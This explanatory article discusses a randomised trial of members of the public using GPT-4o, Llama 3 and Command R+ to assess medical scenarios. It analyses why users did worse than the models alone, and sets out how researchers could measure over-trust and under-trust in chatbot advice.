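The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the control, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

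| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

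The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, but the two groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care. On the trial's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions but not for choosing the level of care, which matters more to a patient who needs help.

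### Where the help was lost

The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on their own but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Much of the drop probably occurred because participants left out details. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant later mentioned more symptoms, which a doctor would have asked about from the start.

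Small differences in what people typed could also greatly change the advice they got. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

More correct answers were lost after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, as at most about half of these conversations ended with the participant naming one. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants chose barely better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

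The participants needed to know which suggestion fitted their symptoms, and the chatbots often failed to make that clear. On one reading, the participants under-used good advice, because they could have doubled their score, to about 69%, by copying down every condition the chatbot mentioned. The researchers didn't penalise wrong conditions, but nobody told the participants to list everything. Such a list would also be little help to a real patient, who couldn't decide whether to stay at home from a list containing both a migraine and a brain haemorrhage.

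There are only a few hints of over-trust. One participant justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". People who had used GPT-4o were also more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had been no better at choosing the right level of care and worse at identifying conditions. But using a chatbot didn't make people more confident in their decisions. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 were about as confident as the control group, and users of Command R+ were less confident.

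Poor communication best explains the results. Participants told the models too little, and the models presented their suggestions badly. Over-trust and under-use may both have contributed to the decisions about care, but the published figures can't separate their effects. A participant who wrongly stayed at home might have followed bad advice from the chatbot or ignored good advice. The main analysis counts the conditions mentioned in each conversation, not how often people followed right and wrong recommendations about where to seek care.

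The models in the trial are now old, and newer ones would probably do better on their own. It is less clear whether their users would do better, since a more knowledgeable model still can't account for a symptom that nobody mentions. A model that asked better questions might help more. AI summaries were still uncommon in search results in the autumn of 2024, but a control group that searched the web today would often be reading an LLM's answer too.

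### When people trust too little

People sometimes do worse with an AI system's help than the system does alone, which over-trust alone can't explain. Bean and colleagues cite two studies of doctors in which this happened. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than either. In the other, doctors with an LLM were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the LLM alone again did best. The doctors must have rejected or failed to use some correct advice.

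People outside medicine do this too. In an experiment mentioned earlier, people overrode an AI's correct advice more than twice as often as its incorrect advice. In Wolczynski and colleagues' personal finance experiment, all the advice was sound, but self-rated experts whose AI always gave advice often rejected it even when their own first choice had been poor. They couldn't see that they had no good reason to prefer that choice.

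Some of this reluctance applies to advice from people as well as machines. In the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, people moved less than halfway towards the suggested figure, whether they thought it came from an algorithm or from other people. Someone who receives an independent estimate as good as her own should usually move halfway. The participants should have moved further, because the estimates they received combined many people's guesses and so were probably better than most of their own. They may have discounted the advice because they knew the reasons for their own guess but not for the other one.

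Too little trust can be as harmful as too much. A patient who ignores a chatbot's correct warning to go to hospital is in the same danger as one who believes its false reassurance. The same person can make both mistakes, accepting a wrong dose and rejecting a correct warning. Her average level of trust might then look about right, even though she misjudged the chatbot's advice both times.

### How to test for over-trust

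To show that people trust a chatbot too much, researchers need to measure how often people follow its right answers and how often they follow its wrong ones. Researchers also need to know how often the chatbot is right in ordinary use, because the same behaviour can be sensible with an accurate chatbot but foolish with one that is often wrong.

Suppose a trusting user accepts 95% of a chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, while a sceptical user accepts 75% and 40%. Both users find the right answer half the time when they reject a wrong one, and end up with a wrong answer whenever they reject a right one.

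| Chatbot is right | Trusting user ends up right | Sceptical user ends up right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 35.5% | 43.5% |
| 50% of the time | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 90% of the time | 86.5% | 70.5% |

The trusting user accepts four out of every five wrong answers, but whether she trusts too much depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If it is wrong most of the time, she would do better to be more sceptical. But if it is right 90% of the time, becoming like the sceptical user would lower her accuracy by 16 percentage points. Experiments with a rigged assistant, or with questions that researchers picked because the model gets them wrong, can therefore show that people follow bad advice, but not that they follow too much advice in everyday life.

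The harm each mistake does still matters. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the trusting user accepts eight wrong answers in every 100 questions and rejects about five right ones. The sceptical user accepts four wrong answers and rejects 22 or 23 right ones. Counting only these two kinds of mistake, scepticism is better if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 4.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of drug doses but is unlikely for film trivia.

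Researchers therefore need questions people really ask, a current chatbot that makes its own mistakes, and a control group that can use its normal sources. They also need many more answers than most experiments collect. If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 answers will include only about 100 wrong ones, compared with 500 in an experiment where it is wrong half the time.

A more direct test would be to encourage a randomly chosen group to check the chatbot's answers when a mistake would be serious, and compare that group's decisions with everyone else's. People had been relying on the chatbot too readily if the group made better decisions and the improvement was worth the time spent checking, but not if the group mostly rejected answers that were right.

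Some of this work could start with the public data from Bean and colleagues' trial. Researchers could classify the level of care the chatbot recommended in each conversation and count how often participants followed right and wrong recommendations. The results would apply only to models from 2024, but they would show whether people who wrongly decided to stay at home had trusted the chatbot too much or too little.
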